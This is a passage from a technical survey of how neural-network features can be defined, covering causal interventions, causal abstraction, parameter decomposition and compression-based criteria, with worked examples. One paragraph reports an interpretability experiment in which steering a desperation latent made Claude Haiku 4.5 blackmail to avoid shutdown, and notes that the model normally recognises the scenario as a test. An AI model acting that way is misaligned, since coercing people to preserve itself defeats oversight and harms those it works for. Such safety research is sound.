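The researchers then collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking latents. In each group, only one latent changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. The group for "What is the colour of a sapphire?", for example, had one latent about naming blue, another about red, green and blue as a set, and a third about colours in general. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the latents in each group by how likely each was to be the one that changed the answer. The score was (*r* − 1)/(*n* − 1), where *r* is the rank of the correct latent among *n* candidates, so a perfect ranking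 scores 0 and guessing scores 0.5 on average.

| Information about each latent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its later connections | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

With four candidates, a score of 0.457 means the correct latent ranks 2.4 on average, and 0.355 means it ranks 2.1. This improvement is small and comes from only ten groups, so it is weak evidence that connections reliably identify causal latents. The grass example is much stronger evidence that latents with similar descriptions can have different effects.

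The difference could matter for safety. The researchers tested several latents related to desperation in a scenario where Claude Haiku 4.5 could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. The model normally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses. Only one latent had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to latents about discussing it. Steering with that latent made the model blackmail, while steering with the others had no effect. This shows the latent can cause blackmail, but not that it would become active enough to do so without steering.

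### Tracking inputs and driving outputs

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured a latent's input and output roles separately. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens its writing vector would promote most if the model converted it directly into output. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they steered strongly with the latent after the words "In my experience," and measured how far the most favoured token on the list rose in rank and probability.

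In a sample of 100 latents from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, high input scores were common in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third. Few latents scored high on both. A latent in layer 8 that fires on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. A latent in layer 22 that promotes "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with the layer 22 latent produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

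The "primary" latent does have an effect. When the team steered strongly with it, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The latent changes what later layers treat as the input, so it could satisfy the causal requirement. Latents in the middle layers often had low scores of both kinds, but they may carry out intermediate steps. If researchers counted a latent as a feature only if it directly promoted its own words, they would exclude much of the computation.

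Arad and colleagues report that removing latents with low output scores makes steering two to three times better. On an existing benchmark, the filtered latents scored 0.546 in layer 20 and 0.470 in layer 31, compared with published scores of 0.191 and 0.140 for sparse autoencoders. But unfiltered latents scored 0.293 and 0.387 in the team's replication, so filtering accounts for only part of the improvement over the published scores.

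The same feature can also both respond to the input and affect the output. *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) edited images to turn green lights red or add stop signs or pedestrians. Among the latents that responded most to each edit, those whose activation rose more also tended to increase braking more when steered. A red light and braking are closely connected in driving, whereas a word in a text can influence what follows in many ways.

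A single cut-off for steering effects would also be hard to justify. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) found that the spacing of an autoencoder's writing vectors partly predicts how much steering a latent needs to produce a fixed effect. A latent could therefore pass or fail the cut-off partly because of how the autoencoder divides up activation space.

### Effects through a dormant pathway

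An intervention can produce the expected output by a route that the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input *x*. Its three hidden units have the values (*x*, 0, *x*), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. Suppose we process the input 1 but patch in values from the input 5:

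| Patch | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Equal mixture of the first and second units | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The first unit varies with the input but is not connected to the output. The second is connected to it but is always zero. Patching along their mixture uses the variation in the first to switch on the second, so it changes the output just as patching the third unit does. A researcher who saw only the outputs could conclude that the mixture carried the signal.

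Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. In a typical test, the model reads that Mary and John went shopping and that John gave some milk to somebody, and it has to supply "Mary" as the last word. They trained a direction in the neurons of one layer so that patching along it would act like swapping the order of the names. The patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 47% on average, but replacing the values of all the neurons in that layer did not reduce it at all. When the team removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Patching along a direction in the running activation that passes between layers reduced the preference by 141%, which means the model usually came to prefer the wrong name. After the same check, the reduction was 128%.

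*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) applies this check to the third unit of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues regard as the real carrier. The unit lost 80% of its effect, so the check can reject a direction that the network uses. Wu and colleagues also note that the GPT-2 patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about distributed representations.

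Their example shows that failing the check does not prove that a direction is illusory, but it doesn't explain why one direction in GPT-2 has a large effect when replacing the whole layer has none. Makelov and colleagues also make a reasonable reply to the 4.2% figure. They argue that several components usually contribute to an answer, so a partial shift from one of them can matter.

Such problems can arise whenever an intervention creates an activation the network would not produce on its own. Suppose natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues found that three common methods push activations away from their natural distribution. The shift can be harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, or misleading if it activates a hidden pathway.

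Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models to test how often a successful patch works through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models' answers stayed the same. They then trained directions that, when patched, would change the models' choice between "he" and "she". For pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their usual range, 81–100% of the successful patches got most of their effect from the planted pathway. Measuring how far a patched activation was from natural ones did not reliably identify these cases.

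Liu and Chen instead limit later neurons to the values they take in ordinary runs and measure how much of the effect remains. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range, compared with about 30% in one test on Qwen2.5-7B. The dormant-pathway problem may therefore be rare in some models, but the test can miss pathways in which each neuron stays within its usual range and only the combination is unusual.

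### Which inputs, and which backups?

Latent A affects the answer about hexadecimal codes but not the answer about grass. It would be odd to say that it stops being a feature whenever someone asks about grass. A definition could instead count something as a feature relative to a stated range of inputs. If the range is a single prompt, latent A is a feature for the hexadecimal question but not for the grass question. If the range includes every activation that an experimenter could create, even the dormant unit in the small copying network qualifies. The range should therefore cover the inputs that the conclusion is about, and include only activations that those inputs can produce.

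Ablation can also miss a real cause. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by McGrath and coauthors that some later parts of a language model are normally inactive but take over when researchers ablate an earlier part. The output then hardly changes, even though the earlier part normally helps produce it. The six neurons that help Llama 3.1 choose a word after "an" pose a similar problem, because they can partly replace one another. Researchers can reduce the risk by ablating suspected backups together, but they must first identify those backups. A clear effect under natural conditions therefore supports a feature more strongly than the absence of an effect counts against it.

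### Can the model report it?

A stricter criterion would count only representations that a model can put into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, July 2026) selects representations this way. For each token in the vocabulary, its method finds a vector that measures how much a small change to an activation would raise the model's probability of producing that token, immediately or later. The method averages this effect over a thousand prompts, so the vector reflects the model's general tendency to produce the token.

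These vectors can affect reasoning even when the model never says the word. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. When the researchers swapped the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant", it answered 6.

Other experiments suggest that reportability is too narrow a criterion for features in general. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped the vectors for "Spanish" and "French". The model then said the passage was in French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. The word "Spanish" was readable in all four tasks, but the swap changed the answers in only two. The model must have tracked the language some other way in the other two.

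Line lengths are an even clearer case. When the model continued text wrapped at a fixed width, it broke lines at about the right place, although no number appeared among the reportable representations. Numbers did appear when the researchers asked for the length of a line. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties then changed the answer from 46 to 65, but the same swap did not affect the line breaks. A definition based on reportability would therefore exclude the character count that the model uses to break lines. Reportability is better suited to identifying the representations that a model uses for explicit answers and flexible reasoning.

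### Applying the requirement

Researchers can test the causal requirement once they have chosen an intervention, a range of inputs, a measure of the output and the smallest effect that counts. However, the requirement does not supply candidate features, and almost any direction that later layers can read will change the output if the activation is pushed far enough along it. The requirement therefore works best combined with another definition, as in Barez and colleagues' account, which also requires the structure to predict a concept.

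Researchers can measure an effect without knowing the features beforehand, so the measurement need not be circular. Circularity becomes a risk when they have to decide whether the effect came through the network's normal mechanism, because they are still trying to discover that mechanism. Comparing the intervention with ordinary runs reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

The requirement also leads to testable predictions. If BERT's final layer relied on information about phrase boundaries to predict visible words, removing that information should have reduced BERT's accuracy, but accuracy did not fall. Even after a successful intervention, researchers need a hypothesis about the network's algorithm to work out which step of the computation the feature carries out.

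## Can a feature be defined as a variable in the network's own algorithm?

Under the computational definition, a feature is a variable in the algorithm the network implements, much as a running total is a variable in a program that adds up a bill.

Researchers often compare the search for such variables to decompiling a program. A compiler translates human-readable code into machine instructions. The translation discards the variables' names, but the machine still has to store their values somewhere. A decompiler tries to recover readable code from the instructions. In the analogy, training is the compiler, the weights are the instructions, and the features are the variables.

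The analogy with a compiled program fails in one respect, because nobody first wrote a readable version of the algorithm that a trained network follows. There may be several equally good ways to write that algorithm down, or no short way.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, state the definition formally. They define a feature as a node in a causal graph, a diagram of which quantities in a computation depend on which others. An algorithm with input *x*, output *y* and one intermediate variable *v* has the form

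*v* = *f*(*x*), *y* = *g*(*x*, *v*).

The function *f* gives the variable's value for each input, and *g* gives the output that follows from that value. Part of a network matches the variable only if it has the right value on every input and the right effect on the output. This is stricter than the causal requirement alone.

### Swapping values between two sums

Causal abstraction turns the definition into a test. Suppose a network adds three numbers, *a*, *b* and *c*. Someone proposes that it first computes *S* = *a* + *b* and then adds *c*. Someone else proposes that it starts with *b* + *c*. Both algorithms always give the same total, so the network's ordinary answers can't settle the matter. An interchange intervention can:

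1. Choose a base input, such as 2 + 3 + 5, and a source input, such as 6 + 9 + 10. *S* is 5 for the base and 15 for the source.
2. Run the first algorithm on the base input, but replace *S* with 15. It now gives 15 + 5 = 20.
3. Run the network on the base input, but patch in the activation that supposedly holds *S* from the source run.
4. Check whether the network also gives 20.

The correct totals are 10 and 25, so the network would not normally answer 20 to either sum. Under the rival algorithm, copying its own variable, *b* + *c* = 19, into the base run should give 2 + 19 = 21.

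An invented layer with two neurons shows what can go wrong. The neurons' values are 0.6*S* + 0.8*c* and 0.8*S* − 0.6*c*. The network's output is 1.4 times the first neuron plus 0.2 times the second, which always equals *S* + *c*. The layer's activation is (7, 1) on the base input and (17, 6) on the source input.

| Copied from the source run | New activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (7, 1) | 10 |
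| Neuron 1 | (17, 1) | 24 |
| Neuron 2 | (7, 6) | 11 |
| The reading along the direction (0.6, 0.8) | (13, 9) | 20 |

The layer does store *S*, but along a direction and not in either neuron. Someone who tested only neurons would wrongly reject the algorithm.

A single pair of inputs is weak evidence, since another direction might give 20 by luck. More pairs also rule out the rival algorithm, in which the layer stores *b* + *c*. This layer has the same activation for 2 + 3 + 5 as for 4 + 1 + 5. If it stored *b* + *c*, copying in 19 would give 21 in the first case and 23 in the second. But copying the same value into identical activations must give the same output.

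### Searching for the direction

In a real network nobody knows the right direction beforehand. Distributed alignment search finds one by training. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, an earlier paper by some of the team behind *Parasite Features*, describe the method, which works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a layer and the number of dimensions that the variable may occupy, and start with some rotation of the activation space.
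2. Rotate the base and source activations, copy the chosen coordinates from source to base, and rotate the result back.
3. Run the rest of the network and compare its output with the algorithm's prediction.
4. Adjust the rotation, but not the network, so that the predicted output becomes more probable. Repeat for many pairs.

Researchers then count how often the network gives the predicted output on new pairs. They call this share the interchange intervention accuracy.

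*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a case where the search succeeded. The task is to look at two pairs of objects and say whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. When researchers looked for these intermediate results in a trained network, no sets of neurons passed the test, but directions did once the search could rotate the layer's activations.

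Geiger and his coauthors include a change of coordinates in their account of what it means to implement an algorithm. One first applies a reversible map from some allowed class, such as the rotations, to the activations, then assigns separate groups of the new coordinates to the algorithm's variables. The network implements the algorithm if interventions on these groups have the effects that the algorithm predicts.

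If the aim is to define a feature, it matters which part of the network each variable is assigned to. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under corresponding interventions without showing where in the network each variable is. Such a match might establish that the network adds in a certain order, but it wouldn't locate the feature.

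### Any algorithm can match almost any network

Everything now depends on which maps are allowed. Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that with no limit on the maps, the test is empty. Any algorithm for a task can match any network that performs the task, under these assumptions:

- The possible inputs form a list, even if it is infinite, as texts do.
- Every layer has a different activation for every input, so no information about the input is lost.
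- In every layer, some activation would lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give one to each of the algorithm's variables and leave at least one spare in each layer.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The proof works because a sufficiently complex map can compute the algorithm itself. No two inputs have the same activation, so the map can identify the input, calculate what *S* should be and output that value as a coordinate. After the swap, the map has to convert the new coordinates back into an activation, and it can give one that leads to whatever output the algorithm predicts. The network only needs to have a different activation for each input and be able to produce each output.

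The theorem doesn't apply to the invented adding layer because the layer doesn't distinguish 2 + 3 + 5 from 4 + 1 + 5. It may apply to large networks, though, because Sutter and colleagues also prove that transformers with random weights almost certainly keep every input distinct, if one ignores numerical rounding.

They also tested whether such a map can be found in practice, since the proof shows only that one exists. They used the same kind of task as Makelov and colleagues, in which a model has to name the person who receives something. The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB ("Mary and John … Mary gave it to") or ABBA. They trained reversible neural networks with up to eight layers to serve as the maps.

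These maps were perfectly accurate on Pythia models with random weights, at every size from 31 million to 410 million weights. They also matched the algorithm to the two smallest models after training, though less accurately, even though those models never learn the task. The largest model began to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly before, during and after this change.

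A network with random weights has not learned to track the order of names. Yet if passing the test were enough to make something a feature, that network would have this feature, along with features from every other algorithm that someone fit to it.

### Replies to the theorem

One reply is that the maps had overfitted, since they failed on test sentences with names that had not appeared in training. A map that matched a genuine variable for word order should have worked with new names too. So it is reasonable to require a match to hold for new kinds of input. But the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, so the requirement helps only if researchers choose a hard enough test. Geiger and his coauthors also think that generalisation and prediction are the best guides to which maps to allow.

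Another reply is to allow only linear maps. In the largest model, the accuracy of the linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, as one would hope of a test of what the model has learned. Sutter and colleagues find this suggestive but admit that they have no argument to support the intuition. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so even linear maps may have learned part of the task.

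Requiring features to be linear would exclude some variables that networks use. The small recurrent networks that store a token's position by size would fail a linear test, although researchers can describe the variables they use to solve their task. In 2025, Geiger and colleagues knew of no such case in a pretrained large language model, which makes the requirement a sensible working assumption for language models. But most searches looked only for linear structure, so the lack of examples is weaker evidence than it seems.

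The same problem came up earlier with probes. A complex probe can learn a property by itself from activations that only identify the input. Researchers proposed measuring how much a probe can memorise, or reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, but they never agreed on a rule. Causal abstraction has this problem too, because a swap tests the map and the network together.

The computational definition therefore needs a rule for how a network may encode a variable, because without one nobody can determine whether a network has the variable *S*. If the rule is that the encoding must be linear, the computational definition includes much of the definition of a feature as a direction or subspace, and adds a condition about the feature's role in an algorithm.

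### Variables that linear maps invent

Even this limit is not always enough. In a second invented adder, one layer holds the finished total *T* = *a* + *b* + *c* in one neuron and *c* in another. The output is *T*, and nothing uses the second neuron. This network never uses *a* + *b*, but the reversible linear change from (*T*, *c*) to (*T* − *c*, *c*) makes it a coordinate, since *T* − *c* = *a* + *b*.

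For the same two sums, the base activation is (10, 5) and the source activation is (25, 10). In the new coordinates they are (5, 5) and (15, 10). Copying the first coordinate gives (15, 5), which converts back to (20, 5), so the network outputs 20 and passes the test for a variable it doesn't have. Geiger and colleagues raise the same worry with a logic circuit that computes its final answer in one step. A rotation would have failed the test here, because no rotation gives *T* − *c* and *c* as its two coordinates.

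*Parasite Features* found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B, which gets over 99% of two-digit additions right. A benchmark had proposed that the model stores whether the ones digits add up to more than 9, which means carrying a 1. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. If so, copying the "no carry" value from the second sum into the first should change the first answer to 81.

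Rotations had failed to find this variable. The team allowed slightly more freedom, a rotation followed by any reversible linear change to just two coordinates, and the swaps then worked much more often. It would be natural to conclude that the carry had been there all along, in a form that rotations could not isolate. Three further results count against that:

- The map had joined two perpendicular directions. One separated sums with a carry from sums without, and the other shifted the answer up or down by ten. Ordinary activations varied along the first direction but stayed in a region where the second had no effect on the answer.
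- Removing both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.
- The team could use the same method to link the carry to shifts of other sizes, which no sensible algorithm for addition would need.

The removal result is especially informative. A model that could no longer tell whether to carry should make many mistakes, because 45% of sums have a carry if all pairs of ones digits are equally likely. Other parts of the model might have compensated for the removal, as the team notes, but that would not explain the other two results.

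The paper calls such a match a parasite feature. Its clearest example comes from Pythia 1B, where the team found a map that made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural, as if English required "the man is" but "the woman are". Models represent both gender and number, and the map connected the two.

This resembles the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues described, but here both directions can be in normal use for separate purposes, so checking for unusual activations might miss the problem. It is better to check where the ordinary activations lie. When the team tested real subject-verb agreement, sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region where the model outputs plural verbs. In the carry and gender cases, the activations had to move elsewhere before the output changed.

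*Parasite Features* also proves that reversible linear maps can create these matches under fairly mild conditions, and that rotations can under stricter ones. Success under swapping is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a variable of the proposed kind.

### Why look in the weights?

In causal abstraction, someone has to propose an algorithm first. Another approach is to try to find the parts of the algorithm directly by splitting up the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training stores a network's mechanisms in its weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them.

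Activations are a less direct source because they depend on the inputs as well as the weights. For example, if earlier layers have sorted photographs of dogs by breed, a layer that passes on its input unchanged will have a cluster of activations for each breed. A sparse autoencoder could find a latent for each cluster, even though this layer does nothing with breeds. The untrained language models that had easily labelled latents are a real example, because much of the structure in their activations came from the text.

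*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) adds that a sparse autoencoder or transcoder, which often has many more units than the network under study, can represent computations that the network could not carry out. Pieces of the original weights don't have this problem, since any combination of them is a set of weights for the same network.

This is a good reason to study weights, but the results still depend on the data. Researchers decide which pieces matter by running the network on a collection of texts, so a mechanism that none of the texts required would look unnecessary.

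### Splitting up the weights

Attribution-based parameter decomposition was the first of three related methods. It treats all the network's weights as one long list of numbers and proceeds in four steps:

1. Create a set of lists of the same length, called components, and train them to add up to the original weights.
2. For each input, estimate how much each component contributes to the output.
3. Keep only the components with the largest contributions, and train them to reproduce the original output by themselves.
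4. Encourage each component to be simple, so that one component can't contain the whole network.

Every component is as large as the network, so the method needs a lot of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reports that the method recovered the known mechanisms of toy models only within a very narrow range of settings. The paper proposes a more robust method that needs fewer computing resources.

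The stochastic method splits each weight matrix *W* separately, into pieces called subcomponents:

*W* ≈ **u**₁**v**₁ᵀ + **u**₂**v**₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent reads the incoming activation along one vector, **v**ᵢ, and writes the result along another, **u**ᵢ. If **v**ᵢ is (0.6, 0.8) and the activation is (4, −3), the reading is 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0, so the subcomponent has no effect on that input. There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Training then works as follows:

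1. A second network estimates the importance *g*ᵢ of every subcomponent for the current input, from 0 (removable) to 1 (necessary).
2. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between *g*ᵢ and 1. Necessary subcomponents stay as they are, while removable ones may stay, shrink or vanish.
3. It runs the network with the altered weights and penalises any change in the output.
4. It also penalises high importance, so that each input needs as few subcomponents as possible.

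Subcomponents that work together can then form a larger component, possibly across several matrices.

The random numbers rule out decompositions that work when all the unneeded pieces are switched off but fail when some are left on. Suppose a network has a single weight of 3, and a decomposition splits it into 3 for texts about Monday, 3 for texts about Tuesday, and a remainder of −3. The pieces add up to 3. On a Monday text, the Monday piece is enough, so a method that switched everything else off would accept this split. But if the Tuesday piece is also left on, the weight becomes 6, and if the remainder is left on instead, it becomes 0. The output is wrong in both cases, so the stochastic method rejects the split.

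According to Bushnaq and colleagues, these methods have recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some that were spread over several neurons, used superposition or had more than one dimension. Earlier work also recovered an induction head, which continues a repeated pattern by finding what followed the current token the last time it appeared. These tests are valuable because the researchers knew the right answer. But they don't show whether a network trained on ordinary text has equally distinct mechanisms, and Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that one must first accept that such mechanisms exist.

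### A language model in ten thousand pieces

Before 2026, researchers had applied the stochastic method to a single layer of GPT-2 but not to a whole language model. Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed a whole model with four layers and 67 million weights, less than a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 8B. They changed the method to search for the most damaging combination of removals as well as trying random ones.

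The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were important for each token. The table shows how well the model predicted text with different subcomponents switched on. The last column gives the fraction of its original training the model had completed when it predicted equally well.

| Subcomponents switched on | Prediction loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
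| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with any importance | 2.94 | 12% |

Together, all the pieces account for most of the model. The short explanation, which uses about 200 pieces per token, loses much more. It still compares well with the 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4, which fell to about a tenth while replacing only one layer, but the models are too different for a close comparison.

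When the team varied the number of subcomponents allowed from half to four times the original, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. By contrast, the number of latents in two kinds of transcoder grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary. This is good evidence that the decomposition doesn't suffer from feature splitting. It is weaker evidence that the subcomponents are the model's real mechanisms, because the number could stay stable even if the decomposition were wrong.

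Some subcomponents did have recognisable functions. An attention layer consists of several parallel parts called heads, and one head in this model mostly attends to the previous token. The team traced this behaviour to a pair of subcomponents that spans several heads. Removing either the pair's interaction or its query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. Treating heads as the natural units would have split this mechanism incorrectly.

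In a study of brackets, a short explanation was misleading because it identified subcomponents that were enough to produce the model's answer but were not how the model got it. After the text "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Fourteen subcomponents produce this answer when all the others are off. An explanation that also had to hold under the most damaging combinations of the other subcomponents needed 158.

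The decomposition itself isn't fully robust to such attacks. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the altered model's predictions differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83, and after 320 steps by 40.2. Pieces that the method marks as unimportant can therefore matter a great deal in some combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because an attacker could add up tiny effects that never matter in practice, but they think their method should do better than this.

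The team also changed the model's behavior by editing one subcomponent, which was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". When they replaced its writing vector with one that promotes the letter "o", the model began to predict surprised faces. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same with fewer side effects, and the team had picked an easy case. The edit still supports their account of the subcomponent, because they chose it based on what the subcomponent reads and writes.

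These results do not specify an algorithm. Bushnaq and colleagues can trace which pieces influence which others, but those traces alone are not enough to calculate the model's output. They also lack a general measure of how simple a piece is, and use proxies such as the number of inputs for which it is needed. Finally, a subcomponent is an operation, whereas a feature is supposed to be a variable. The variable could be the number that a subcomponent reads and passes on, but that number needs an interpretation, like any other reading along a direction.

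### Is the definition usable?

To apply this definition, researchers need a proposed algorithm, a layer and a class of maps. They can then follow a clear procedure of swapping the values and comparing the outputs. The carrying and gender cases show that they also need to check whether the network depends on the variable and where the network's ordinary activations lie. Parameter decomposition does not need a proposed algorithm, but its choice of pieces depends on the data and on how it measures simplicity, and nobody has applied it to a large language model.

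The definition need not be circular, because someone can write down *S* = *a* + *b* without having looked inside the network. The restriction on which maps are allowed is harder to justify independently. Researchers prefer linear maps because they believe that networks encode variables linearly, but much of their evidence for this comes from methods that assume it. Evidence that the search did not use, such as a map's success on new kinds of input, can avoid this circularity.

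This definition does better on predictions than any of the others so far, because it specifies the exact output that should follow each swap, including outputs the network would never normally give. A failed prediction is informative as long as the search for the variable was good enough.

Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence from interventions generally doesn't single out one algorithm, but a class of explanations that the experiments can't distinguish. Some of these may be rivals, which further swaps could separate. Others may describe the same computation at different levels of detail, and Williams and colleagues see causal abstraction as a way to accommodate several such levels. For example, a network that computes *S* and then adds *c* also implements the coarser algorithm "add the three numbers", which doesn't include *S*. Whether *S* is a feature then depends on how detailed an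 account of the network one wants.

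## Can compression decide which features count?

If the right level of detail depends on which account of the network one wants, researchers need a way to choose between accounts. They can use the minimum description length principle from information theory, which is to choose the account that takes the fewest bits to write down. This principle is a version of Occam's razor.

### Counting the bits

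A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so picking one of eight equally likely options takes three bits. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, imagine sending a network's activations to a friend, who has to rebuild them to within a chosen error. The message has two parts:

- the dictionary, which the sender transmits once;
- the data given the dictionary, which means the active latents and their values for each activation.

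The description length is the total number of bits needed to send the dictionary and the activations encoded with it. A larger dictionary takes more bits to send, but it can shorten the encoded activations because each one needs fewer latents.

If *L* latents out of *D* are active and each value takes *B* bits, the second part takes at most about *L*(*B* + log₂ *D*) bits per activation. Ayonrinde and colleagues compared three ways of describing GPT-2's activations, with 7 bits for each value:

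| Description | Numbers to send | Size of dictionary | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| An existing sparse autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The raw activation | 768 | None | 5,376 |
| One entry for every possible text of 128 tokens | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 13,993 |

The comparison favours the autoencoder, which loses 7% of the variation in the activations while the other two lose nothing. The last figure is also too high. The formula gives 7 + 1,999 = 2,006 bits, but *Interpretability as Compression* multiplied the two numbers instead of adding them, as one author explained in the paper's online discussion. The autoencoder still has the shortest description after this correction.

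A more serious problem is that these figures leave out the bits needed to store the dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues argue that, with enough data, these bits become negligible per activation. That is true of a dictionary with a fixed size, but one that memorises the data grows with it. With a billion activations and one entry for each, picking an entry takes only 30 bits. Memorisation takes many more bits overall because storing each entry takes 5,376.

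### Why sparsity is only a proxy

Penalising active latents shortens the list of values to send, but it ignores the cost of specifying which latents are active. Suppose two properties, A and B, are each present in 10% of inputs. A dictionary could have one latent for each, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". A latent that is on with probability *p* takes an average of −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits, which gives these totals:

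| How often A and B occur together | Two latents: average active | Two latents: bits | Three latents: average active | Three latents: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 8% of inputs (closely linked) | 0.20 | 0.938 | 0.12 | 0.685 |

The three latents are sparser in both cases, but they shorten the description only when A and B are closely linked. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest using this difference to decide when feature splitting is worthwhile.

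The shortest description can also be less sparse than a longer one. Suppose half of all inputs are about animals and half of those are about birds. Separate latents for "bird" and "other animal" take 1.62 bits per input. A code that first states whether the input is about an animal and, if so, whether it is about a bird takes 1.5 bits. But this code has 0.75 latents active on average instead of 0.5, so it would incur a larger sparsity penalty.

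### Compression that people can understand

A short description may be useless as an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that compressing a file into a zip archive doesn't obviously help anyone understand it.

Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a condition called independent additivity, which requires the explanation of several latents together to be approximately the sum of their separate explanations, just as someone who understands "big", "blue" and "ball" can understand "big blue ball". Without this condition, a reader might have to learn how the latents interact, and 25,000 latents form more than 300 million pairs.

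A decoder that adds up one vector for each latent meets the condition, but an arbitrary nonlinear decoder need not. The condition also requires a code in which the bits for a set of latents equal the sum of the bits for each. Ayonrinde and colleagues make an exception for latents that form a tree, such as "animal" and "bird", because people can understand each tree separately. The condition is reasonable for explanations, but it comes from the limits of human memory, and a network could use variables that make sense only in combination.

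To test the approach, Ayonrinde and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits:

1. They fixed the acceptable reconstruction error at 0.0150.
2. They trained autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and sparsity levels that all had about this error.
3. They rounded the latents' values to about 5 bits, which barely changed the error.
4. They added up the average number of bits for each latent and chose the autoencoder with the lowest total.

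A dictionary of intermediate size gave the shortest description. Its latents looked like pen strokes that could belong to several digits. Smaller dictionaries had latents for dots or small fragments, and larger ones had latents that resembled whole digits from the collection.

This is encouraging, because strokes are a sensible way to describe handwriting. But the autoencoders described images rather than a network's activations, and the team judged the latents by eye. Ayonrinde and colleagues also cite a 2023 experiment by Trenton Bricken and coauthors on artificial data, where a related measure dipped at dictionary sizes that matched the true number of features. That is better evidence that counting bits can reveal the true number of features, at least when the data are sums of separate features.

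### Three colours and three shapes

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith gives the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately. Six vectors can describe them, with two active per picture, but a penalty on the number of active latents favours nine vectors, one for each combination of colour and shape, because only one is then active per picture. Smith takes six to be the true number of features.

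The dictionary's cost favours six. If the activation space has 100 dimensions and each number takes 8 bits, a vector takes 800 bits, so the nine vectors take 2,400 more bits than the six. The cost of describing each picture depends on the code. Suppose all nine combinations are equally common and each property is either present or absent:

| Code | Bits per picture with six vectors | Bits per picture with nine vectors | Shorter description overall |
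|---|---|---|---|
| Choose any two of the six, or any one of the nine | log₂ 15 ≈ 3.91 | log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 | Nine, beyond about 3,300 pictures |
| State separately whether each vector is active | 5.51 | 4.53 | Nine, beyond about 2,450 pictures |
| Choose one colour and one shape, or any one of the nine | log₂ 3 + log₂ 3 ≈ 3.17 | log₂ 9 ≈ 3.17 | Six, always |

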